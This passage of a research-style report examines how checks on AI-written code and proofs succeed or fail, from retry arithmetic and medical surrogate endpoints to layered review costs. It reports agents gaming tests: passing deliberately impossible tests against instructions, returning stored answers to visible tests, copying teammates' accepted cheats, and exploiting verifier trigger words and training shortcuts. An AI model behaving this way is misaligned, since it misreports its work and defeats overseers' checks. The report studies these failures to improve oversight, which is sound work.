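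| Every line counts once | 0.90 |
| Every pull request counts once | 1.19 |
| Every block of added lines counts once | 1.56 |
| Every line counts once, using only code they could follow for at least eight months | 1.70 |
| Every line counts once, using only repositories with both Devin and human code | 0.62 |

One pull request explains much of this. It contains 41.7 per cent of all Devin's lines, and fewer than 5 per cent of its lines changed during the study. It therefore makes Devin's code look durable when every line counts equally, but has little influence when every pull request counts equally. The eight-month requirement excludes it.

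The estimate of uncertainty matters just as much, because a single commit can rewrite thousands of lines in one project, and those lines are not independent evidence. Devin's code changed significantly sooner than human code in 15 of the 22 cross-repository analyses when lines were treated as independent, but in only 3 when the analyses allowed for lines in the same repository changing together. Shuffling the labels at random also produced about 3. These results don't establish that Devin's code lasts as long as human code. Only 31 repositories contained both, so a comparison within repositories could have detected only differences of about threefold or more (a ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13).

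Results were more consistent for agents that a developer supervises more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot. With the stricter estimate of uncertainty, 24 of 44 analyses found that these agents' code lasted longer than human code, 19 found no difference, and one found that it changed sooner.

How long code survives would be a doubtful measure of its quality even if it were measured perfectly. After correcting for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate that only about one in four modifications fixes a defect, in both agent-written and human-written code. The rest include new features and tidying. Useful code may change often because people keep building on it, and a serious fault can remain for years in code that nobody uses.

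### Whether trial cases predict value in use

Since outcomes take long to arrive, evaluators usually test a checker on trial cases with known answers. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied whether the results predict how useful the checker is later. Agents carried out office tasks in web services, such as reassigning issues in a project tracker. For each task, a language model wrote a checking program that compared the records before and after the agent's work. The researchers first ran each program on a panel of trial cases, some correct and some with a fault. They then used it as a gate. The system delivered the agent's work if it passed the check. Otherwise, the system told the agent that its work had not been accepted and let it continue, at most twice.

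The study paired checking programs with 44 agent runs and started the gate from two points in each run, one partway through and one at the end. In the 33 pairings where the program made no errors on its panel, the system delivered correct work from both starting points 32 times. In the 11 where the program made at least one error, the system did so only once. The gate withheld 17 results, all in those 11 pairings, and 13 of the 17 were correct.

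A faulty gate can also damage good work. In one case, an agent correctly assigned issues to the current Backend team, but the gate rejected this, so the agent moved two issues to an old team. The gate passed the new version, and the system delivered it.

The link between trial results and later performance is partly built in, since a program that rejects correct work on the panel will probably withhold it in use. Ning and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Their panels also used the same starting records as the later runs, so such a forecast requires known answers for the conditions in which the checker will work. Panels based on the original records, which the model had used to write the programs, predicted later performance somewhat less well. Of the 36 pairings whose programs passed these panels, 32 delivered correct work from both points. Three of the four failures involved programs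 that made errors once the records changed.

An accurate checker can still have little value. The agents' finished work was already correct in 42 of 44 runs, so even a perfect gate could have improved only two. For partly done work, the researchers used no checker and just asked the agent to finish the request without undoing anything. This led to correct delivery in 42 of 44 cases, compared with 33 when the checking programs acted as gates.

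### Recalibrating a judge from outcomes

If a judge forecasts badly, a company can use past outcomes to improve it. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that uses them to rewrite a model judge's instructions. The judge grades old changes whose outcomes the company knows. Another model then examines the cases where the verdict didn't match the outcome, and proposes edits to the instructions. Each new reason to fail a change must come with a new reason to pass one, so that the judge doesn't drift towards rejecting everything. The system repeats this up to five times and selects the version of the instructions that does best on a separate set of changes.

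When hidden tests supplied the outcomes, the judge's agreement with them rose from 0.36 to 0.60 on 85 new tasks, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In this experiment, the judge could compare each change with a known good solution.

Without that solution, the judge had less evidence to use, even with better instructions. AutoRefine includes a "teacher", a model that receives the judge's evidence plus the outcome and sets a case aside if it can't explain the outcome. It set aside 12 of 13 failures, because the failing code looked correct, and none of 72 passes. Two teams of engineers reviewed similar cases without knowing the outcomes, and of 25 failures that the teacher had set aside, one team missed 23 and the other missed 22. A company in this position needs to give its judge better evidence, such as the result of running the code.

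For many changes, the only outcome is whether people merged or abandoned them. Shahidi and colleagues used these outcomes to recalibrate the judge of an agent that speeds up software. Agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.51 on 17 held-out recent changes, but fell from 0.50 to slightly below zero on 16 older changes from earlier versions of the agent's workflow. Both samples are tiny, but the reversal suggests that a judge's calibration can stop being valid when the agent changes.

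The new judge improved mainly at recognising good work. On a larger set of 43 recent changes, some of which the researchers had used to choose the final instructions, it passed 18 of the 20 that people merged, up from 12, and rejected 12 of the 23 that people abandoned, up from 11. This suited a team that wanted to avoid losing good changes, but it would do little for a company worried about double charges.

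Merges and abandonments are also unreliable labels. Some changes end up abandoned because they duplicate others or because a clean-up program closes them, and the teacher can exclude these. It is much worse at detecting bad work labeled as good. When the researchers switched some labels at random, the teacher kept 19 of the 22 abandoned changes that had been relabeled as passes. If the payment company merged code with a hidden double charge, the judge could learn to approve similar code.

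The problem gets worse once the judge decides which changes go ahead, because its verdicts then determine which outcomes it can learn from. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that repeatedly refitting a model only to the cases it accepted can leave it arbitrarily far from the solution it should reach. In the paper's example, every accepted case turns out well, so the data contain no failures. Most of the changes in Meta's comparison were made before the team could see the old judge's verdicts, so the comparison largely avoids this problem. A company that lets its judge block changes would have to keep investigating a random sample of the rejected ones.

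### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medicine has a longer history with measures that stand in for later outcomes, known as surrogate endpoints. Researchers use these markers in place of what matters to patients, such as how they feel or how long they live. *Scoping and targeted reviews to support development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions* lists shorter follow-up, fewer patients and lower costs as the reasons for using them. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, describes blood pressure as a well-accepted example. Lowering it brings no immediate benefit that patients notice, but trials had shown that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes.

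Other markers have misled doctors. After a heart attack, patients with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so drugs that suppress those heartbeats seemed likely to save lives. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials, reported in 1989 and 1992, in which the drugs suppressed the heartbeats but increased deaths. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* adds that fluoride treatment made bones denser but led to more fractures, and cites the statistician Fleming's warning that a marker's correlation with an outcome does not make it a valid substitute for that outcome.

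A marker can be correlated with an outcome without being a safe substitute because a treatment may affect the outcome in other ways. The statistician Prentice proposed a strict criterion to exclude this. In symbols, with Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome, its central condition is:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once someone knows the surrogate, learning which treatment the patient received should not change their forecast of the patient's outcome. The heart drugs failed this test because patients whose heartbeats they made regular were in more danger than those heartbeats indicated. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criterion a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

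Current guidance in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* recommends two kinds of evidence. Patients with better surrogate values should have better outcomes, and treatments that improve the surrogate more should also improve the outcome more. A surrogate can meet the first condition but do poorly on the second. *Timing and extent of response in colorectal cancer* cites research on breast cancer in which patients whose tumours disappeared after drug treatment lived longer. Yet across randomised trials, a treatment's effect on how often tumours disappeared accounted for only 9 per cent of its effect on long-term prognosis.

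The same thing can happen when the payment company switches to a new coding agent, even if nobody has selected or trained it to pass the company's tests. Suppose the old and new agents each write 1,000 changes and the company releases only those that pass.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that pass | 600 | 800 |
| Faults among changes that pass | 12 (2%) | 40 (5%) |
| Faults among changes that fail | 40 (10%) | 30 (15%) |

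For both agents, changes that pass contain fewer faults than changes that fail, so passing is correlated with good work. But the new agent's changes pass more often and still cause more than three times as many faults in released code. Perhaps its code keeps the list of payment keys in one server's memory, which works in tests that use only one server.

The company can't detect this from the old agent's record, however long it is. It needs to compare agents on both passes and later faults, ideally by assigning them similar changes at random. One comparison isn't enough to show whether higher pass rates generally bring fewer faults, which is why medical researchers combine many trials.

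METR's five models provide a small comparison of this kind, with maintainer acceptance as the outcome. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests noticeably more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes because they rejected most of the additional passing ones for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, so its acceptance rate rose more than its test score would suggest.

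## What happens to a check when work is selected or trained to pass it

People usually measure a check's error rates on work that wasn't produced to pass it. Those rates may not hold once passing becomes the goal. Suppose the payment company's tests miss one in ten of the faulty services its agent writes on a first attempt. If the agent keeps trying until the tests pass, the company will receive far more faulty services than that figure suggests.

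A company can let an agent retry until an attempt passes the check, let it revise its code against tests it can see, or train the model on the check's verdicts. Retrying only selects among attempts the agent would have made anyway, while revising lets the agent tailor its code to the tests. Training changes the model, so whatever it learns about passing carries over to later tasks.

### Retrying until something passes

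Suppose a generator is correct 5 per cent of the time, and a check passes 95 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. The chance that an attempt is correct and passes is 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75 per cent, and the chance that it is wrong and passes is 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5 per cent. So 14.25 per cent of attempts pass, and one in three of those is correct.

With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.1425)²⁰, or 95 per cent. An accepted answer is still right only one time in three. The system now returns a correct answer on about 32 per cent of tasks, up from 5 per cent with one attempt, and a wrong answer on about 64 per cent, up from 10.

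Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If q is the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all, the chance of ending with a correct answer after N attempts is:

(q/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

More attempts bring the bracketed term closer to 1, but the result never exceeds q/s, which is one third here. To make nine in ten accepted answers right with this generator, the company would have to cut the false-pass rate from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

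The one-in-three figure holds if every task is equally hard and each wrong answer has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing. In practice, a generator's attempts at the same task resemble each other. If its wrong answers to a task are all the same, a fixed set of tests either passes all of them or fails all of them. Retrying then works well on tasks where the tests catch the mistake, because only a right answer can end the search. Where the tests miss it, the wrong answer usually passes on the first attempt. Tasks can also vary in difficulty, with the generator often right on a few and never right on the others.

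| How attempts at a task are related | Tasks with a passing answer after 20 attempts | Passing answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts are independent and all tasks equally hard. | 95% | 33% |
| The wrong answer to a task is always the same, and the check misses it on a tenth of tasks. | 66% | 86% |
| The generator is right half the time on a tenth of tasks and never on the rest. | 89% | 10% |

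With a single attempt, all three rows give the same result: 14 per cent of answers pass, and a third of those are right. So the company can't use error rates measured on single attempts to predict the results of 20. In the middle row, most accepted answers are right, but on the tasks where the check misses the mistake, about 95 per cent of accepted answers are wrong, and running the same tests again won't reveal this.

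Iyengar's data show how much problems vary in difficulty. One small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved an average mathematics problem 27 per cent of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding more judges did not reliably catch wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight model judges, and the majority verdict of nine judge calls was no better than a single call. On a set of hard science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine calls raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

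In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the limit on what retrying could achieve on two sets of programming problems. They used each set's ordinary tests as the check and a much larger collection of tests to decide which accepted programs were right. Several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of their accepted programs were wrong. The share of accepted programs that were wrong also grew with the number of attempts, since the models solved the easy problems early and kept retrying the hard ones.

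Retrying can therefore do harm even if attempts cost nothing. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. If attempts are independent, accepting any answer from the generator that is right 5 per cent of the time does more harm than good on average once the harm from a wrong answer exceeds half the benefit of a right one.

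A stronger generator changes the check's error rates too. On one of the same sets of problems, Iyengar found that the ordinary tests passed 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31 per cent of those by GPT-4o. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time, and the tests pass all of its right programs and 31 per cent of its wrong ones. About 3 per cent of the accepted programs are then wrong. Someone using the 1.5 per cent rate measured on the weaker model would expect 0.2 per cent.

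### Revising against tests the agent can see

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write large programs while running visible tests. The 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each visible test checks one feature, while held-out tests combine the same features in ways the specification requires. In a database task, for example, visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test checks both in one query. A reference program passes all the tests, so none of them is impossible.

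Nearly all the agents' final programs did very well on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the held-out tests. The gap was larger for weaker models and for longer programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

A program can do worse on held-out tests than on visible ones without having gamed the visible ones, because combining features is harder than building each one alone. A programmer who had never seen the tests might also show this gap. Zhao and colleagues call it the "reward hacking gap" and treat any gap as gaming, but their own inspection found that deliberate exploits were rare. The usual failure was a program whose features worked separately but not together. For example, a payment service might handle retries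 and refunds correctly but refund a retried payment twice.

One of the exploits gives the clearest evidence that selection did harm. An agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. The search program that chose among the agent's versions replaced it with one that returned stored answers to the visible tests. That version passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

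More searching did not reliably close the gap, and widened it in several settings. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task but raised it by 25 points on the compiler.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) distinguishes exploitation from lack of skill by altering the tests of existing coding tasks so that no correct program can pass. Each alteration either changes one expected result or adds a test that contradicts another, as if the payment specification required one charge after a retry and a test expected two. The instructions told agents to leave the tests alone and to stop and report any flaw they found, so every pass meant the agent had broken the rules.

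GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks based on real software projects that had one changed result, and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. On short programming problems with one changed result, it passed only 2.9 per cent. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

The agents' circumstances mattered a great deal.

| Change to the set-up | Effect on forbidden passes |
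|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, on short problems | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%, but OpenAI's o3 only from over 85% to 33%. |
| Several submissions with feedback instead of one | The average over all models rose from 33% to 38%. |
| A way to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. |
| Hidden tests | The rate fell to nearly zero. |

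Hiding the tests also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored that performance and prevented tampering, though agents could still write code that recognised a test.

An agent can also game a check on its explanations. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, studied an agent that designed prediction models and explained its choices, for example by claiming that a certain input mattered. The check was to remove that input, retrain the model and see whether accuracy dropped. When the agent could run this check before submitting, it made fewer claims on four of six datasets and a larger share of them passed, but its explanations held up less well on new data. The study used one language model and three runs per dataset, and the scoring method may explain part of the decline.

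Lee and colleagues also found that their check had barely influenced the agent's choices in its original configuration, so the fact that the agent didn't game the check there was no evidence that the check could withstand gaming. The payment company would face the same problem if it judged how robust its tests were from agents that had never seen them.

### When agents see an accepted cheat

Agents that work in teams can also learn from each other how to pass a check. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, using short problems from Zhong and colleagues' benchmark. Each problem had a faulty test that correct code fails, and the instructions forbade writing code to fit that test. An automatic check accepted code that passed the visible tests.

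In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

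Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Acceptance may act as permission, or the cheat may show the agent code that works. Both seem to matter. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents copying the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent, which supports the first explanation. Most agents still copied it, which is consistent with the second. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

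The cheating partly carried over to new work. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours but no verdicts. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12 per cent. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the problem.

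A false pass can cause more false passes, and measuring the false-pass rate of agents working alone would miss this effect. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only problems that honest code couldn't pass, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary projects. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82 per cent when the record labelled it accepted. Vaid therefore suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

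### Training on noisy verdicts

A check that is too weak for retrying until an answer passes may still be good enough for training. In a common method, the model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. This works if correct answers score higher than wrong ones on average, even if most passing answers are wrong.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this method mathematically for random errors. If a is the false-pass rate and r the false-rejection rate, the useful signal is:

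J = 1 − a − r

In their model, the probability p of a wrong answer changes over time at the rate:

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the scores. Only J can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of change. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls toward zero, and noise only slows this down. If J is zero, nothing improves, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. The check in the retry example has a J of 0.85, so it could train a model well even though two thirds of the answers it passes at the start are wrong. The equation also shows that a model that is never right (p = 1) can't learn, because there is no correct answer to reinforce.

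Experimental results are mostly consistent with this when errors are random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that a model's best score on programming tests was 0.892 when both error rates were 5 per cent and 0.869 when both were 30 per cent. The score fell to 0.781 when both were 50 per cent, where the verdicts carry no information. Most settings had only one run. Tolerance for errors also varies between models and subjects. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models tolerated up to 70 per cent wrong labels in mathematics and science but did worse on graph problems with 50 per cent wrong labels.

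*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) seems to contradict these results. It found that training on wrong labels did clear damage, which none of several improved algorithms prevented. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, attributes the conflict to the kind of error. The wrong labels in *Noisy Data* came from the model's own mistakes, so training on them rewarded errors the model already tended to make, whereas random errors favour no particular wrong answer.

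A check's errors are most dangerous when a model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the check wrongly passed any answer containing a certain word. The model's accuracy after training was 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent when it was trained on correct verdicts. If 1 per cent of wrong answers contain such a word before training, an audit at that point would find a false-pass rate of 1 per cent and J close to 1. Once the model learns to put the word in every answer, the false-pass rate rises to 100 per cent and J falls to zero.

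A flaw of this kind doesn't always lead to collapse. In the same experiment, the model did not exploit a word that earned a pass only half the time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested naturally occurring flaws by training copies of a small model on 250 programming tasks. Some copies were rewarded using the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and others using about a hundred extra tests per task. The original tests passed the same wrong programs every time, and about half of the false passes involved real bugs.

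These false passes raised the training score by 8.4 percentage points but did little measurable harm. On new tasks, the models trained with the extra tests did only 0.2 points better, and the preregistered analysis ruled out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. The share of false passes did not grow during training. One likely reason is that the wrong programs that passed one task's weak tests were no use on other tasks, whereas a magic word works on every task. The models were small and the training short, so larger models might still learn to exploit such tests.

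### Monitoring how a model passes

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* judges training checks by three criteria: scalability (whether the check is practical to run on every attempt), faithfulness (how much of the user's intent it reflects), and robustness (whether its verdicts stay reliable while a model is learning to pass it). The paper argues that most checks meet only two. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but capture little of the user's intent. Model judges are scalable and faithful, but a model in training can exploit them. Expert review is too expensive to scale.

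For coding tasks, the team tried to improve both the tests and the way models passed them. A model judge explored each task and removed those with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. Tasks the model never solved were much more likely to have these defects. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

The team also added a monitor that examined each attempt's commands, file accesses and network use. When an attempt matched a known type of shortcut, such as looking up an existing solution, the algorithm reduced its reward. A separate model regularly reviewed new attempts for shortcuts the monitor had missed, and the team added those that recurred to the list of known types. The table gives averages over three benchmarks.

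| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without a detected shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passes with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A reader who saw only the last row would conclude that the monitor made the model worse. The study's introduction attributes the improvement to both the task filter and the monitor, but the detailed comparison is between training with and without the monitor.

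The figures may also be too favourable. The monitor used in training also determined which passes counted as clean, so a pass that relied on a shortcut it missed would count as clean. Regular updates reduce this risk, but a stronger test would be to have people, or a monitor not used in training, check a sample of the clean passes.

### Whether a fixed check can stay effective

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed check can remain effective as models improve. Its results support this for tests used without the monitor, where the pass rate stayed high late in training while the share of clean passes fell sharply. Iyengar's finding that the same tests pass far more of a stronger model's mistakes also supports this conclusion.

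Other results don't fit such a general claim. In Zhao and colleagues' study, stronger models had smaller gaps between their performance on visible and held-out tests, and Zhang's weak tests did little damage over the period studied. A fixed check becomes less reliable when it has errors that the generator can find and trigger repeatedly more easily than it can solve the task. More capable models are better at both exploiting errors and solving the task, so capability alone doesn't determine whether the check will become less reliable.

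A sound proof checker is a counterexample, because it accepts only valid proofs, however capable the generator is and however many attempts it makes. If the check in the retry example had the same false-rejection rate but no false passes, 20 attempts would produce an accepted answer on 62 per cent of tasks, and all the accepted answers would be correct.

The Qwen Team supports its view by citing Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. But a checkable proof can settle a particular case without such an algorithm, as with Fermat's Last Theorem.

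The guarantee covers only the formal statement and depends on the checker having no bugs, as the flaw in Lean showed. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 problems in five formal-proof benchmarks, including statements that were trivially true and statements that nobody could prove. If the payment agent writes the statement as well as the proof, training could teach it to define a retry so narrowly that the theorem is easy to prove. The company can prevent this by writing the statement itself and locking it before the agent starts.

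Even then, a fixed set of theorems eventually stops being useful for training. Once the model proves all of them on every attempt, the scores are all the same and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. The company would then need harder theorems, but it could keep the same checker.

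## How the properties trade off in working oversight setups

Most working setups combine several checks. The payment company might run tests on every change, have a model review the changes that pass, and ask engineers to read some of what remains. Each check has its own error rates, cost and delay, so the company has to decide how much to use each one.

### Three layers on 1,000 changes

Suppose agents write 1,000 changes, of which 200 are defective. Tests catch 60 per cent of the defective changes and reject 5 per cent of the good ones, leaving 80 defective and 760 good. A model then reviews those 840, catching half of the defective changes and rejecting 10 per cent of the good ones. This leaves 724 accepted changes, 40 of them defective.

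The defective share has fallen from 20 to 5.5 per cent, but the two layers also rejected 116 good changes, about one in seven. The model review rejected 76 of these and caught 40 defective changes, while the tests rejected 40 and caught 120. Every further layer adds to this loss. Five checks in a row that each reject 10 per cent of the good work reaching them would let only 59 per cent through.

If the review shares the tests' blind spots and catches only a quarter of the defects they missed, 60 of the remaining 744 changes are defective. The company might not notice, because rejecting 96 changes instead of 116 could just as well mean that the code had improved.

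Sion and April have data on how much a second layer adds. Over five runs with 46 planted faults, tests their verifier wrote from the specification alone caught 213 of a possible 230. A second set, written after the verifier had seen the code and the first set, caught 87 per cent of the same faults, but only 7 of the 17 (41 per cent) that the first set had missed. With the other provider's model as verifier, the corresponding figures were 58 and 28 per cent. The verifier could aim its second set at the gaps in the first, so this is probably a favourable case for a second layer.

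Engineers could read all 724 accepted changes, which would take 241 hours at 20 minutes each. If they catch 60 per cent of the 40 defects in those changes, they remove 24 and leave 16, spending about 10 hours per defect removed.

Reading a tenth of the changes takes 24 hours. A random tenth contains 4 defects on average, and the engineers remove 2.4 of them, which is still 10 hours per defect removed. If the company can pick out a riskier tenth that contains half of all the defects, the engineers remove 12 of the 20, at 2 hours each. The company has to rank the changes using something other than the model review, because a model that missed a defect will probably also rate that change as safe.

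The random sample is still useful for measurement. Finding 2.4 defects in a tenth of the changes, with readers who catch 60 per cent, implies about 40 in total. The same calculation on the risky sample would give 200. The random estimate is rough, because a sample this small would reveal no defects about 9 per cent of the time. A company could put most of its reading time into risky changes and pool the results of a small random sample over several months.

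These numbers also show how much reading time independence saves. To get from 60 defects back to 40, engineers would have to read 413 randomly chosen changes, which takes 138 hours. The company avoids that work if its model review has different blind spots from its tests.

### Spending a feedback budget

*Feedback, Evidence, and Trust* (2026), a textbook chapter from Harvard's engineering school on AI-assisted chip design, treats checking as a budgeting problem. A chip designer can afford thousands of rough estimates, hundreds of simulations, a few dozen trial layouts and almost no mistakes in finished silicon. The chapter recommends a "feedback budget ledger" that records what each source of feedback costs, how long it takes, how reliable it is, how many runs are available and what kind of decision it can support. It gives two formulas:

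B = Σ nᵢcᵢ

Vᵢ ≈ ΔConf(d | eᵢ) / cᵢ

B is the total budget, nᵢ is the number of checks of type i, and cᵢ is the cost of one. Vᵢ, the value of one such check, is how much its evidence eᵢ changes confidence about decision d, divided by its cost. By this measure, an hour of expert review that catches a basic security flaw can be worth more than 100 hours of computing that slightly narrows an estimate of power use. The chapter presents the formulas as a prompt for reviewers and warns against inventing precise numbers for confidence.

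The payment company can use the number of defects removed as a proxy for confidence. Suppose a test run costs £0.05, a model review £0.50 and an engineer £60 an hour.

| Check | Changes checked | Total cost | Defects removed | Cost per defect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 1,000 | £50 | 120 | £0.42 |
| Model review | 840 | £420 | 40 | £10.50 |
| Engineers read the riskiest tenth | 72 | £1,440 | 12 | £120 |
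| Engineers read a random tenth | 72 | £1,440 | 2.4 | £600 |

Each later check costs more per defect found because it costs more to run and fewer defects are left to find. This is a reason to run cheap checks first. Running the model review before the tests would add £80 to the cost of the review and produce the same result.

The table leaves out the time people spend on false alarms, which can be large even when a check's computing bill is small. The Harvard chapter says the ledger should include this cost. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to clear each good change that a check rejected, the model review's 76 false rejections cost £1,140, and its cost per defect rises from £10.50 to £39. The tests' cost per defect rises to about £5.40.

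Vᵢ also does not account for the stakes. An hour of checking that makes the company 10 points more confident about the colour of a button has the same Vᵢ as an hour that makes it 10 points more confident about double charges. The chapter deals with stakes separately, by the kind of decision the evidence has to support.

### How much evidence a decision needs

Under the chapter's rule, a decision should require more evidence the harder it is to undo and the further the damage from a mistake can spread. The chapter distinguishes five levels of commitment, and the table adds comparable steps for the payment company.

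| Level | In chip design | For the payment company | Role of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Generate candidate configurations | Sketch three ways to recognise a retry | Broad use |
| Experimental | Run a series of simulations | Try the code on a test server | Automatic, with review |
| Implementation | Change the circuit description | Merge the retry code | Bounded, with checks that can reject the work |
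| Integration | Change an interface between subsystems | Change the key that every shop must send | Advice, or action after a person approves |
| Irreversible | Commit to the masks used to make the chip | Charge real customers' cards | An accountable person decides from independent evidence |

A candidate x may go ahead at level k only if:

valid(x) and Eₖ(x) ≥ τₖ and ρₖ(x) ≤ ρmax,ₖ

To qualify for a given level, a candidate must break no declared rule, its evidence E must reach that level's threshold τ, and the remaining risk ρ must be small enough. If a requirement isn't met, the designer can settle for a lower level, obtain the missing evidence or reject the candidate. The chapter explains that in practice E and ρ are each a checklist rather than a single number, and that people set the thresholds by judgement.

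In the layered example, reading one randomly chosen accepted change takes 20 minutes and has a 3.3 per cent chance of removing a defect, so it is worth doing only if an escaped defect causes more than about 10 hours of work. A misaligned button that someone can fix in an hour is well below that threshold. If a double charge causes 200 hours of work, the company should read every change that could lead to one, even though the checks and their error rates are the same in both cases.

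More evidence helps only if it covers what matters. In one of the chapter's examples, an AI-generated chip design leads for weeks on a simplified model of performance. The advantage disappears when the designers convert the design into circuits, because the model left out the timing problems and crowded wiring that the design creates. The chapter recommends running a stronger check after a win on a simplified model, and never committing to a design because of that win alone.

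The chapter also describes Spectre and Meltdown, security flaws in processors that became public in 2018. For two decades, designers had made chips faster by having them guess which instructions would come next and by sharing internal memory between programs. The chips computed the right results, so they passed every functional test. But secrets could leak from one program to another through the shared memory, and no routine check covered this. Few engineering decisions are harder to reverse than a chip design, but a rule that only required more evidence for such decisions would have led to more functional tests, which would have missed the flaws.

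### Three setups compared

The table describes three ways in which people now check AI-produced work.

| Property | Agent-written software, checked by tests, a model and people | Mathematics, checked in Lean | Empirical research by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle strength | Moderate. In the example, 94.5 per cent of accepted changes are good. | Nearly conclusive for the formal statement. | Good for a measured score, poor for novelty and interpretation. |
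| Scope | Wide but patchy, since each layer examines different things. | The formal statement and nothing else. | Usually the final result, not the reasons for it. |
| Independence | Partial. The layers may share blind spots. | High for the proof checker, low for the written paper if the same model helped to write both. | Often low, with one model judging another. |
| Feedback latency | Seconds for tests, hours or days for people. | A day to 11 days for some recent results, and longer for people to understand them. | Days for a project, much longer for an outside replication. |
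| Actionability | High if a failure comes with a counterexample. | High for whoever is writing the proof, low for a reader who wants to know why the theorem is true. | Low, because it is hard to tell which step went wrong. |
| Predictive validity | Known only where someone tracks later outcomes. | Very high for correctness, mostly unknown for usefulness. | Poor for ratings of new ideas. |

### Software released through several layers

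Each software check is limited on its own, and the setup depends on combining them. Passing the checks doesn't guarantee a good outcome later. For example, METR's maintainers rejected most of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

Philipp's security software had more layers of checking than usual, and the official test values, the connection to OpenSSH and the human reviewer each caught something the prover had missed. Two other tools checked for code whose running time depends on secret data, because those timing differences can reveal a key to an attacker even if every output is correct.

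Philipp also shows why one of the layers has to be a person. After the agent was forbidden to assume unproved conditions, it began excluding code from the proof. Some code, such as the part that handles network connections, does have to stay outside the proof, so an automatic ban on exclusions would have been wrong and a person had to judge each case.

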